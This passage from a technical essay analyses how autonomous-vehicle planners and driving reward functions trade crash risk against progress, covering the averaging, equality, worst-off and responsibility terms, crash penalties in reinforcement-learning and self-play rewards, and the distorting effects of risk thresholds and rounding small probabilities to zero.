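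This result looks worse because $H$ is itself a probability. Option A gives the two people a 60% and a 50% chance of serious injury, while option B gives each of them a 50% chance. B is better for one person and no worse for the other, but the planner chooses A. The worst-off term leaves out the probability of a collision and uses the probability of injury in a collision as a measure of how bad the injury is. This is partly justified, since impacts that are more likely to cause a serious injury are also more likely to kill. Reducing the weight of the worst-off term to below 0.375 of the others would reverse the choice.

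Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the design soon after it appeared, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argued that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of the principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The three cases support the second point. A weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts between aims, so this opposition is not a fault in itself, but it makes the outcome depend on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues did not fix.

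### Dilution

Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that the risk score has the same range in light and heavy traffic. As a side effect, counting people who are in no danger lowers the score of a dangerous manoeuvre.

In the cyclist example, overtaking exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.02, and staying behind scores 0.008 for delay. The figures below for this example assume that only the cyclist is at risk and that each term has a weight of 1.

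| Road users counted | Sum | Average | Equality | Average + equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The danger to the cyclist is 0.02 however many road users the planner counts. If it counts only its own car and the cyclist, the average is 0.01 and the car stays behind. Adding the oncoming car, which is part of what makes overtaking dangerous, lowers the average to 0.0067. This is below the penalty for waiting, so the car overtakes. With ten road users the average is 0.002, and the car also overtakes.

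Dividing by $n$ effectively changes the risk weight from 1 to $1/n$. This doesn't affect the ranking of trajectories when the planner compares only their average risks, because every candidate has the same divisor. It does matter when the planner weighs risk against delay or comfort, which it does not divide by $n$. A developer could tune the weight on a quiet road until the car drives well there, but on a busy street where $n$ is five times larger, the planner would give risk one-fifth as much weight relative to delay.

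The equality term delays the change but does not prevent it. With one endangered person, the term equals $0.04/n$ here, so the two terms together fall below 0.008 once there are eight road users. A plain sum would avoid the problem but make the car more hesitant in a crowd, where many small risks add up. There is some reason for that hesitation, since more people could be hurt there.

The worst-off term does not shrink as more people appear. In the example, the risk of 0.02 came from a 4% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, so with $\gamma = 1$ the term is 0.5. That overwhelms everything else. Geisslinger sets $\gamma$ by experiment to bring the term into the range of the others, but the choice is delicate. With an exponent below about 7, the term alone exceeds 0.008. Because it ignores probability, the car would then refuse to overtake to save this much delay even with metres to spare.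 With an exponent above about 9, the car makes the dangerous overtake when ten road users are present. With a hundred, the range that avoids both errors shrinks to between 7.0 and 7.1. (This assumes that staying behind carries no possible harm.)

The group penalty that Beckers and colleagues propose behaves differently. The cyclist's risk exceeds the average by 0.010 with two road users and by 0.018 with ten, so bystanders make it easier to see that the manoeuvre puts one person at greater risk than the others.

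### Levelling down

The equality term has another defect, which philosophers call *levelling down*. The term rewards a planner for reducing the inequality between two people, whether the planner does so by helping the one in more danger or by endangering the other.

Suppose two trajectories leave a cyclist at a risk of 0.02. One of them puts the car's passenger at 0.01. The other passes a concrete barrier more closely and puts the passenger at 0.02 as well, which does nothing for the cyclist. With equal weights, the average and equality terms give

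| Risks (cyclist, passenger) | Average | Equality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| (0.02, 0.02) | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

The planner therefore chooses to pass closer to the barrier, which makes one person worse off and nobody better off. The worst-off term will not correct this as long as the cyclist is still the person who could be harmed most.

The same flaw can arise with other numbers. If the lowest risk in a group of $n$ people rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the average rises by $\varepsilon/n$ and the equality term falls by $2\varepsilon/n$. Endangering the safest person therefore lowers the combined cost whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, whatever the size of the group. That person may be the car's own passenger or somebody on the far pavement. Setting $w_E$ below half of $w_B$ removes the incentive but also limits how much the planner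 can do to even out risk.

Geisslinger recognises that the equality term, used alone, can favour two high risks over two low ones, as in case 2 above. The other terms prevent that extreme result, but with equal weights they do not prevent the milder one.

The group penalty also allows levelling down. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.008 and each person counts as a group. Risks of (0.02, 0) trigger the penalty because the first person's risk is 0.010 above the average. Raising the second person's risk to 0.01 reduces that gap to 0.005, which avoids the penalty. With a large $\alpha$, the planner would therefore put the second person in danger even though this makes the first no safer.

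### A discount for rule-breakers

The responsibility term lets a planner give less weight to people who create the danger themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair, and that without it pedestrians might learn to step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop.

To assign responsibility, the planner computes a *reachable set* for each road user, the area that the person could physically and legally reach by a given time. The person is not responsible under the traffic rules for a possible collision inside this area. If the person could reach the collision point only by breaking a rule, the planner assigns them a responsibility value $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Motor vehicles also receive a small $r_i$ for their mass, and a driver who hits someone from behind is responsible because that driver had more ways to avoid the crash.

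In the dissertation's formula, the average and the discount combine to

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i)\,R_i$$

A pedestrian with $r_i = 0.5$ and a risk of 0.02 thus counts the same as a law-abiding pedestrian with a risk of 0.01. Suppose a swerve would remove that risk but expose the passenger to a risk of 0.015. The car would swerve without the discount but keep going with it. Whether this is fair depends on why the pedestrian is there. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless person differs from one running for their life, and that the software may have too little information to tell them apart. They leave open how large $r_i$ should be for each kind of violation.

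Geisslinger warns that if the discount subtracted from the cost for a rule-breaker's risk is badly scaled, the car would deliberately try to increase that risk. He prevents this by keeping $r_i$ below 1 and dividing the discount by $n$, as the average already is. The preprint of the earlier article leaves out that division. Without it, if there are ten road users and one has $r_i = 0.2$, that person's risk has a weight of 0.1 in the average and −0.2 in the discount. The total weight is −0.1, so the car would lower its cost by endangering that person.

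The preprint has another apparent slip in its equation for the total risk cost, which has $-w_B J_B$ where the responsibility term belongs. Taken literally, the equation cancels the average risk and leaves only the equality and worst-off terms. The surrounding text makes clear that the last term should be $J_R$, and the dissertation prints it correctly.

Even the corrected formula does not quite deliver what Geisslinger promises, because the safeguard covers only the average. The equality term still rewards levelling down, and the discount strengthens that incentive. When a rule-breaker has the lowest risk in the group, the car gains by adding to that person's risk if $w_E > w_B(1 - r_i)/2$. At $r_i = 0.5$, an equality weight of just over a quarter of $w_B$ is enough.

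### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their "ethical" planner with a selfish one and a standard one that ignored risk. They used 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and handmade traffic scenes, and gave all the principles equal weight. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

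Since nearly all risks were close to zero, the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everybody compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner then moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, lowering their risk by more than it raised the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore the higher risk, because a collision harms them more.

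The comparison is reasonable evidence that a planner puts other people at less risk if it counts them at all, although the crashes harmed them about as much as under the selfish planner. It provides little evidence about the equality and worst-off terms, because it did not include a planner that used only the average, which would also count other people. The 100 highest risks also could not show whether the planner with those terms had sometimes raised a low risk to match a higher one.

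Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, moved the same planner back towards the plain sum by adding a term for the total risk to the car and everybody else. The term applies only when that total exceeds a reference value, which is the total divided by the number of entries in the car's list of risks. A positive total always exceeds this value if there is more than one entry, so in practice the term is almost always the plain sum.

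| Harm in 2,000 scenarios | Original planner | With summed risk |
|---|---|---|
| All road users | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| The car | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Everybody else | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Of these, vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, while harm to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11%. Their share of the harm outside the car rose from 29% to 42%. Critics of the plain sum would expect this, and Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on the new term may be responsible. But they had also replaced the network that predicts other road users' paths, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. A few crashes could also account for a rise this small.

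Tolksdorf and colleagues (February 2026) instead had the car estimate the risk of a collision twice, from its own point of view and from the other road user's. The *egoistic* version of their planner minimises only the first estimate, the *altruistic* version only the second, and the *collective* version the average of the two. They ran all three in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merging and highway traffic, and varied how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do.

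The collective version reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, and increased the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car stopped and let the vehicle pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the others could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind them.

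The altruistic version had the worst overall result. It put the car at considerably more risk than the collective version did, without consistently making other people much safer. It could also still get in other people's way. At the T-junctions, when the others were very uncertain about its path, its average distance to the nearest vehicle was 3.6 metres, against 4.1 for the egoistic version.

The collective cost has no equality term, so it does not reward raising anyone's risk just to make risks more equal. It still dilutes individual risks, because Tolksdorf and colleagues divide the risk by the number of other road users but do not divide the penalty for leaving the planned path or speed. Some of their scenarios contain more than 20 other road users, so a serious risk to one of them counts for less than a twentieth of what it would if that person were the only other road user.

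## How much crash risk a score accepts in exchange for progress

After combining everyone's risks into one figure, a planner must still weigh that figure against progress. In the cyclist example, a single weight did this. The rewards that researchers use to train driving policies seldom contain such a weight. They add points for each metre or second of driving and deduct points for a collision, and the relative sizes of these amounts implicitly set how much crash risk is accepted in exchange for progress.

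Knox and colleagues calculated how much crash risk published reward functions accept in exchange for progress. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details missing from the articles. Their main test compares a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a trip in which the car never leaves its parking space.

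### The exchange rate on a one-kilometre trip

Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1 km trip, so completing the trip scores 1,000 and staying parked scores 0. If a crash deducts 100 points, a car that crashes halfway ends with 500 − 100 = 400. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even when a crash at the halfway point is certain, and this holds for any penalty below 500.

With a penalty of 1,500, the halfway crash scores −1,000 and the order is right. But the score still tolerates some crashes, and the *indifference point* measures how many. It is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally well. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and all the others end in a crash halfway, then at that point

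$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Here this gives $1000p - 1000(1-p) = 0$, so $p$ is one half. For every crash, the car completes one full trip of 1 km and one half trip of 0.5 km, so the score is indifferent at one crash per 1.5 km. For a trip of length $L$, the general formula is

$$d = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

where $d$ is the distance per crash. With 1 point per metre and a parked score of zero, $d$ in metres is simply equal to the penalty in points, because a crash every 1,500 metres wipes out exactly what the car earns over those 1,500 metres. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of a billion points, a million times the value of the trip.

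Rewarding only arrival has a limited effect on the accepted crash risk. If the car earns its 1,000 points at the destination and nothing on the way, a halfway crash with a penalty of 100 scores −100, which is rightly worse than parking. But the indifference point, where driving and parking score the same on average, is still only 0.6 km per crash.

A policy that can avoid a crash without losing progress will do so under any of these scores, since crashing also forfeits the rest of the trip. The indifference point therefore does not predict how often a trained car will crash. The exchange rate matters when driving more safely means making less progress. With the 1,500-point penalty, a crash halfway through the trip scores 2,000 points less than finishing. If the score also rewards saving time, a risky overtake that gains more than 20 points is worth a 1% chance of such a crash.

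### What the published rewards allowed

Knox and colleagues studied ten rewards closely, and this calculation was possible for nine of them. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the halfway crash a higher score than staying parked. The table shows three of those seven and the two that did not.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Km per crash at the indifference point |
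|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | +501 | 0 | none exists |
| A roundabout task in CARLA | +601.5 | −50 | none exists |
| CIRL, a driving policy trained in CARLA | +16,900 | 0 | none exists |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | 1.02 |

In the first three rows, driving never scores worse than parking, however often the car crashes halfway. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for the worst possible damage to the car, so the car recovers the lost points by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a collision, which the car recovers in about 0.2 seconds at its ideal speed. CIRL's reward deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 100 points for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so a full second in that lane loses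 ten times as many points as hitting a pedestrian.

These rewards still discouraged crashing, because a collision ended the drive and any further reward. But this implicit penalty shrinks as the car nears its destination. In the CARLA reward, a crash halfway along the route forfeits about 500 points of progress, while one in the last ten metres forfeits about ten. The reward therefore protects a pedestrian near the end of the route much less than one near the start.

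The two rewards that ranked the trips correctly still allowed very frequent crashes. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far various American drivers travel per police-reported collision. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied that age group's crash risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, would accept a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, whose rate works out at roughly one collision per 2,000 km.

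The comparison is rough, since police reports miss many minor collisions and a simulator counts every one. To close the gap, however, the drunk teenager would need to have about 2,000 collisions for each one the police recorded. The result also depends on the assumed speed, because LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of the speed and Knox and colleagues used the car's average, a walking pace of 1.35 metres per second. If the crash happened at 50 km/h and everything else stayed the same, the indifference point would rise to about 87 km per crash, which is still far too lenient. (Their article prints the score of the halfway crash as −515.71, but both the reward function and their final result require −2,342.)

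One of the seven rewards that failed the parking test came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say the safety standards of real roads should not apply to it. None of these articles presented a finished product. Their rewards were good enough to get a simulated car to drive, which was usually the purpose.

### The eight checks

The parking test and the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward or cost function. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault, while failing any of the last three is a reason to examine the function more closely.

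| Check | Problem | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for driving habits rather than outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly, 2 more arguably |
| 2. Preference order | A trip that people consider worse scores better | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Indifference point | The score tolerates too many crashes | all 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained policy has a bad habit that earns points | no blatant case, one mild one |
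| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score | all 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | no count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the learner behaves well | all 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The article omits part of the reward or of the task's rules | 9 of 10 |

*Reward shaping* means adding points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, so that the learner gets feedback before it completes a trip. The reward functions in the 13 publications gave points for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each of these is sometimes the wrong thing to do. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

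A penalty on something people really want to avoid can also work against safety in a particular moment. A fuel penalty, for example, slightly discourages accelerating out of danger. But because people want to save fuel, any trade between fuel and risk improves the overall result if the weights are right. Driving in the centre of the lane has no such value of its own, so giving up safety for it gains nothing.

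Some methods shape a reward without changing which policy is best, but they require designers to keep the shaping terms separate from the true reward. Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping, but none of the eight said which terms were shaping and which were the true reward, or guaranteed that shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only three of the eight reported the total reward their policies earned. The others measured success differently, so it is hard to tell whether a crash happened because the algorithm learned poorly or because the reward hardly discouraged crashing.

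The mild loophole was in the racing game, where the reward penalised distance from the middle of the track, so the car stayed there instead of taking the fastest line. To look for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues used a list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They admit that this check is highly subjective. As an example of redundancy, they describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, so that damage weighs too heavily compared with injury to people.

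### Why designers keep the penalty low

Trial and error may partly explain the lenient crash penalties. All eight teams started with a sum of weighted terms and adjusted the weights or the terms until the learner drove satisfactorily. Early in training, a learner crashes constantly. In the one-kilometre example, a policy that crashes every 200 metres scores better than parking only if the penalty is below 200 points. With a penalty of a billion points, the learner scores best by staying parked, but then it gathers no experience from which to improve. A designer who sees this will naturally lower the penalty.

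Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning. If so, a penalty that suited those less skilled policies will be too low for the much better final one.

Large penalties for rare events also make learning noisy, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, showed. They consider a manoeuvre such as overtaking that scores $-r$ if it causes an accident, which has probability $p$, and otherwise scores between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average score by $pr$. If that is tiny, the learner may do better by overtaking recklessly than by sometimes staying in its lane. The penalty $r$ must therefore be much larger than $1/p$, or more than a billion if accidents are to be as rare as one in a billion. But the variance of the score $R$ then becomes enormous:

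$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

In the one-kilometre example, suppose one trip in a million ends in a crash, with a penalty of a billion points. The standard deviation of a single trip's score is then about a million points, while a completed trip earns only 1,000. If the learner updates its policy after every 1,000 trips, 99.9% of these batches will contain no crash, and careless driving will appear to carry no penalty. A batch with a crash will show an average loss of about a million points per trip, too large for the learner to detect anything else in that batch. Measuring the average score to within 10 points would take around ten billion trips.

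A standard way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual score, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this fails here because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They instead take safety out of the learned reward. A learned policy decides, for example, which cars to give way to, and a conventional planner then looks for a trajectory within hard safety limits. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the same point about variance but keeps safety within learning. Because routine driving contributes nothing on average to the learning signal, the paper estimates that signal only from crashes, near misses and other critical events.

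Knox and colleagues offer two solutions to the first problem, a car that stays still. Designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or they can set the true crash penalty at the level society would want, start with a lower one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. In the one-kilometre example, a policy that crashes every 2 km would still gain from driving under any penalty below 2,000 points, and one that crashes every 100 km would gain under any penalty below 100,000. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the earlier, lower penalties no longer affect which policy is best.

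This is a sensible answer to the freezing problem, but the signal is still noisy. If crashes become ten times rarer and the penalty ten times larger, the variance $pr^2$ also grows tenfold, so the signal is noisiest when the penalty reaches its proper level. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

The plan also needs a true penalty to aim for. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the score in money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, an invented figure, the penalty for one death would cancel the reward for 11.6 million kilometres of travel. Whatever one thinks of pricing lives, this method forces the designer to state openly how much travel is treated as equal in value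 to a life.

### Penalties in recent self-play training

Most of the surveyed rewards were written for a single learning car. Several recent systems use *self-play*, in which one policy controls many cars in a simulator and learns from their encounters with each other. Simulation on this scale makes crashes easy to collect, which should ease the problem of rare events, but the penalties for crashing have remained low.

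*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or for leaving the road. Cars carry on after a crash, so one that hits another vehicle once and still reaches its goal scores +0.25, more than if it had stayed parked.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. A car gains 0.25 points at each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. It loses $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points if it collides with another vehicle, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $C$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $C$ is 1, a crash at 50 km/h loses the car 2.39 points. It regains them in fewer than ten waypoints, so about 0.65 km of driving offsets one crash.

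The penalty also rises slowly with speed. The penalty for a crash at 50 km/h is only 1.4 times that for one at 25 km/h, whereas in the earlier harm-curve example, doubling the change in velocity made serious injury about nine times as likely.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher penalty. Its "careful-driver" setting deducts $3 + 0.1v$ for a collision and gives 1 point for reaching the goal, plus a very small reward for moving. For a 200-metre trip at 10 metres per second, the score breaks even at about one crash every 0.86 km.

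| Reward | Crash penalty | Reward for progress | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 0.75 | 1 at the goal | 4 crashes per 3 completed trips |
| Sisask and colleagues, strictest setting, 50 km/h | 2.39 | 0.25 about every 69 m | 1 crash per 0.65 km |
| Rowe and colleagues, careful driver, 200 m trip | 4 | 1 at the goal | 1 crash per 0.86 km |

The last two rewards pass the parking test that most of the older ones failed. At their indifference points, however, they accept at least as high a crash rate as LeTS-Drive's reward does, and more than 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager.

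Both teams vary the penalty between simulated drivers instead of raising it over time. The policy receives each car's penalty as an input and learns to drive accordingly, so the traffic includes both careful and careless drivers. This may also help with freezing, since the careless drivers keep moving and gathering experience. For testing, the researchers use a penalty that produces careful driving.

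The variation is also direct evidence that the size of the penalty affects behaviour. Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions involved at least one car with $C$ below 0.1, for which the penalty for a crash at 50 km/h is smaller than the reward for one waypoint. Such cars should make up a tenth of the traffic and appear in about 19% of pairs of cars, so a pair that included one was roughly four times as likely to collide as a pair that did not.

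Collisions with the edge of the road followed a different pattern. Cars with a very low penalty hit the edge more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car has little to gain from hitting the edge, so a modest penalty is enough. Cutting in front of another car can save time, so the size of the penalty is more likely to matter there.

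The best evidence that a lenient score can still produce safe driving comes from Gigaflow, the system on which both teams modelled their rewards. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow's policy, trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. Sisask and colleagues put this at more than 3 million km, which is millions of times the distance between incidents that a reward like theirs requires. With enough practice, the policy evidently learned to avoid nearly all crashes without giving up much progress.

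But Gigaflow's policy achieved this in self-play, where every driver it met had learned from the same training. In CARLA, where different software controls the surrounding traffic, it did collide with other vehicles. Sisask and colleagues say their own better policy had a broadly similar collision record there. That policy had 15 collisions with vehicles, three of them while it was in the oncoming lane to pass another car, and not all were its fault. They consider its collision rate too high for real roads and think it relies too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. A higher penalty might make it pass less often, but would not teach it how drivers outside its training behave.

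Rowe and colleagues also found the opposite problem, excessive caution. They compared a self-play policy with one of the same design that had learned from human driving. The self-play policy crashed at an average speed of 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the other. But it scored lower in the hardest tests, where some cars deliberately try to cause a collision, because it gave way to them and often got stuck. It was too hesitant for some of this traffic even though its teacher had learned from a reward under which a crash every 0.86 km was acceptable.

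## How cut-off thresholds distort decisions

With a weight or a crash penalty, a large enough gain in progress can justify any amount of danger. A threshold prevents this by keeping the planner below a set level of risk, however much time it could save by exceeding it. Designers also use thresholds to rule out behaviour they dislike, such as hard braking for no reason. But a threshold makes the car's behaviour change abruptly at a chosen value, even though the danger on the road changes gradually.

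### A maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues enforce their maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$, by sorting candidate trajectories into four validity levels. A trajectory whose risk exceeds $R_{\max}$ cannot be in the top level, and the planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectories. The lower levels let the planner choose a trajectory even when every option is bad.

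The limit must be above zero, because a car that refused every risk of collision would never move. Speed limits and rules on following distance already imply a view of how much risk is worth accepting to keep traffic flowing, and Geisslinger and colleagues want an explicit number so that society can debate it. They leave its value open but suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication. They expect people to demand much greater safety from a self-driving car. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, argues that a threshold also lets the planner use less important aims to choose between trajectories that are all safe enough.

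In the cyclist example, suppose that the limit is 0.01, that only the cyclist is at risk, and that the planner averages the risk over two road users, the car and the cyclist. If the planner estimates the cyclist's risk at 0.009, the average is 0.0045, which is less than the 0.008 penalty for waiting, so the car overtakes. If the estimate is 0.011, the average is 0.0055, still less than the penalty, but the cyclist's risk now exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind.

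The evidence in these two cases is almost the same. If a collision would have a harm of 0.5, the estimates correspond to collision probabilities of 1.8% and 2.2%. If the forecast has a sideways uncertainty of 0.3 metres, moving the cyclist's predicted position by 2.5 centimetres is enough to change one probability to the other, and no planner can predict a cyclist's position three seconds ahead that precisely.

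With a weighted sum, the choice also flips at some point, but the two options have equal costs there, so a small error in the estimate does little damage. At a threshold, the options can have very different costs. Here, overtaking has the lower cost in the planner's own calculation on both sides of the limit, by about 0.003.

Replanning makes the problem worse because the planner checks the limit in every planning cycle. Suppose the true risk is 0.011 and errors in the estimate push it below 0.01 in 30% of cycles. If the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five cycles will permit the overtake. The car then pulls out, and if the next estimate is above the limit, it has to drop back while beside the cyclist. A designer could reduce this wavering by setting a higher limit for continuing a manoeuvre than for starting one, but the car would then sometimes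 continue when dropping back would be safer.

### Five people at 0.009 and one at 0.011

The limit applies to each person separately. Suppose a car can take one of two paths through a group of pedestrians. The first puts one pedestrian at a risk of 0.011 and nobody else in danger, while the second puts five pedestrians at a risk of 0.009 each. The planner rejects the first path because it exceeds the limit and takes the second, although the expected number of serious injuries is about four times as high (0.045 against 0.011). The first path also has the lower average risk, but the planner compares averages only among valid trajectories.

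Limiting the risk to each person makes sense because a planner could otherwise put one pedestrian in great danger to save many people a little time. That reason hardly applies here, since the pedestrian at 0.011 is only slightly worse off than each of the five at 0.009.

Geisslinger and colleagues do combine the risks of several possible collisions when they check the limit, but only for their own car:

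$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

If the car might collide with any of five other vehicles, and each collision poses a risk of 0.009 to the car's occupants, the combined risk is 0.044 and the planner rejects the trajectory. If the same five collisions each pose a risk of 0.009 to the people in the other vehicle, the planner checks each risk separately and all five pass. The stated reason for the difference is "information asymmetry", presumably because the planner knows which collisions its own car might have but not what other dangers each road user faces. This explains why it cannot compute a stranger's total risk, but it could still add up the risks that its own car imposes on strangers and limit that sum too.

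The limit also applies to each manoeuvre separately. A hundred manoeuvres at 0.009 all pass, yet together they carry an expected harm of 0.9, or almost one serious injury, and about a 60% chance of at least one. Most risks in the simulations were close to zero, so a car would probably not drive this near the limit often, but the limit does nothing to prevent it. Because the limit applies to single manoeuvres, it is also difficult to derive $R_{\max}$ from the safety of human drivers, which is normally measured as a rate of injuries over distance. To convert that rate into a limit for one manoeuvre, a developer would have to know how often the car comes close to the limit in each kilometre.

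### What happens when no trajectory is valid

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues drops comfort and mobility from its objective function when no valid trajectory remains. This is sensible in a real emergency, when avoiding a collision matters more than a passenger's comfort. But a slight change in the estimated risk can also trigger this mode and completely change the car's priorities.

Suppose the gentlest available braking leaves a risk of 0.0110, and the hardest leaves 0.0109. If the limit is 0.012, both trajectories are valid, and the planner brakes gently because the small reduction in risk isn't worth the discomfort. If the limit is 0.010, neither is valid, so the planner brakes as hard as it can. Here, lowering the limit for safety causes an emergency stop that reduces the risk by only 0.0001.

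Hard braking can also endanger the people in a car behind. The planner accounts for this risk only if it correctly estimates how well the following driver can respond. The 2,000 simulated scenarios could not test this, because the other road users never reacted to the car.

### Small probabilities treated as zero

Some thresholds apply to a probability before it enters the score. Li and Okhrin's collision check, for example, sets the probability to zero unless the predicted outlines overlap. Such shortcuts save computation, and people take them too, as most do when they drive to the shops without thinking about the chance of a fatal crash.

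Beckers and colleagues describe a manufacturer that must decide how fast its driverless cars should normally travel. In their example, a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. They assign a value of 1 to a quick, safe trip, 0.9 to a slower safe trip, and −1,000,000 to a fatal crash. Most people would prefer a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing these figures.

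Expected value favours the slower speed:

$$\text{at the limit:}\quad 0.999999 \times 1 - \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0$$

$$\text{at 80\%:}\quad 0.9999995 \times 0.9 - \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.4$$

Their measure of harm gives the same ranking. With a default of 1, the slower car causes a harm of 0.1 on almost every trip, because its passenger arrives late. Driving at the limit causes a death only on the one trip in two million where the slower speed would have prevented it, which gives an expected harm of about 0.5. The other fatal crashes in the example happen at either speed. Changing the default to 0.9 removes the harm of arriving late but not the harm of dying, so the slower speed still has the lower expected harm.

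To match people's preferences, Beckers and colleagues round the one-in-two-million probability of a fatal crash down to zero and the probability of a trip without a fatal crash up to one.

| Measure | At the speed limit | At 80% of the limit | Better speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | about 0 | about 0.4 | slower |
| Expected harm, default 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | slower |
| Expected harm after rounding | 0 | 0.1 | faster |

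Rounding removes the deaths from the calculation but leaves the delay. Over 100 million trips, driving at the limit kills 100 people and driving at the slower speed kills 50. On the example's scale, the 50 additional deaths count as a loss of 50 million, compared with 10 million for the late arrivals caused by driving slower.

A designer could also make the planner choose the faster speed by giving time more weight relative to a death. If a death counted as 150,000 rather than a million, the expected harm of driving at the limit would be 0.075, less than the 0.1 for being late. Anyone who thought this value too low for a life could see it and object. With rounding, the planner chooses the faster speed even if a death counts as a trillion.

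Rounding also makes all risks below the cut-off look the same. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100,000, and a change saves one second per trip but raises the risk of a fatal crash from one in two million to just below the cut-off. The change would improve the score, but over 100 million trips it would kill almost 950 more people.

Beckers and colleagues introduce the example as a case where taking expectations leads to unreasonable conclusions. But, as with the headaches, they support the weighting only by describing how people choose. They note that people tend to underweight small probabilities when judging from experience and overweight them when judging from a written description. Someone who has recently lost a relative in a car crash would probably also overweight the risk of driving.

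That does not justify rounding the risk to zero, especially for a manufacturer. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, would on average have one every 1,000 years, so personal experience provides almost no evidence of the danger. A company whose cars make 100 million trips at the same risk would see about 100 deaths. The example also counts only the death of the driver, who chose the car. In reality, some of the dead would be pedestrians and cyclists, who had no say in whether the manufacturer rounded their risk to zero.

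### Braking limits in the Tempe crash

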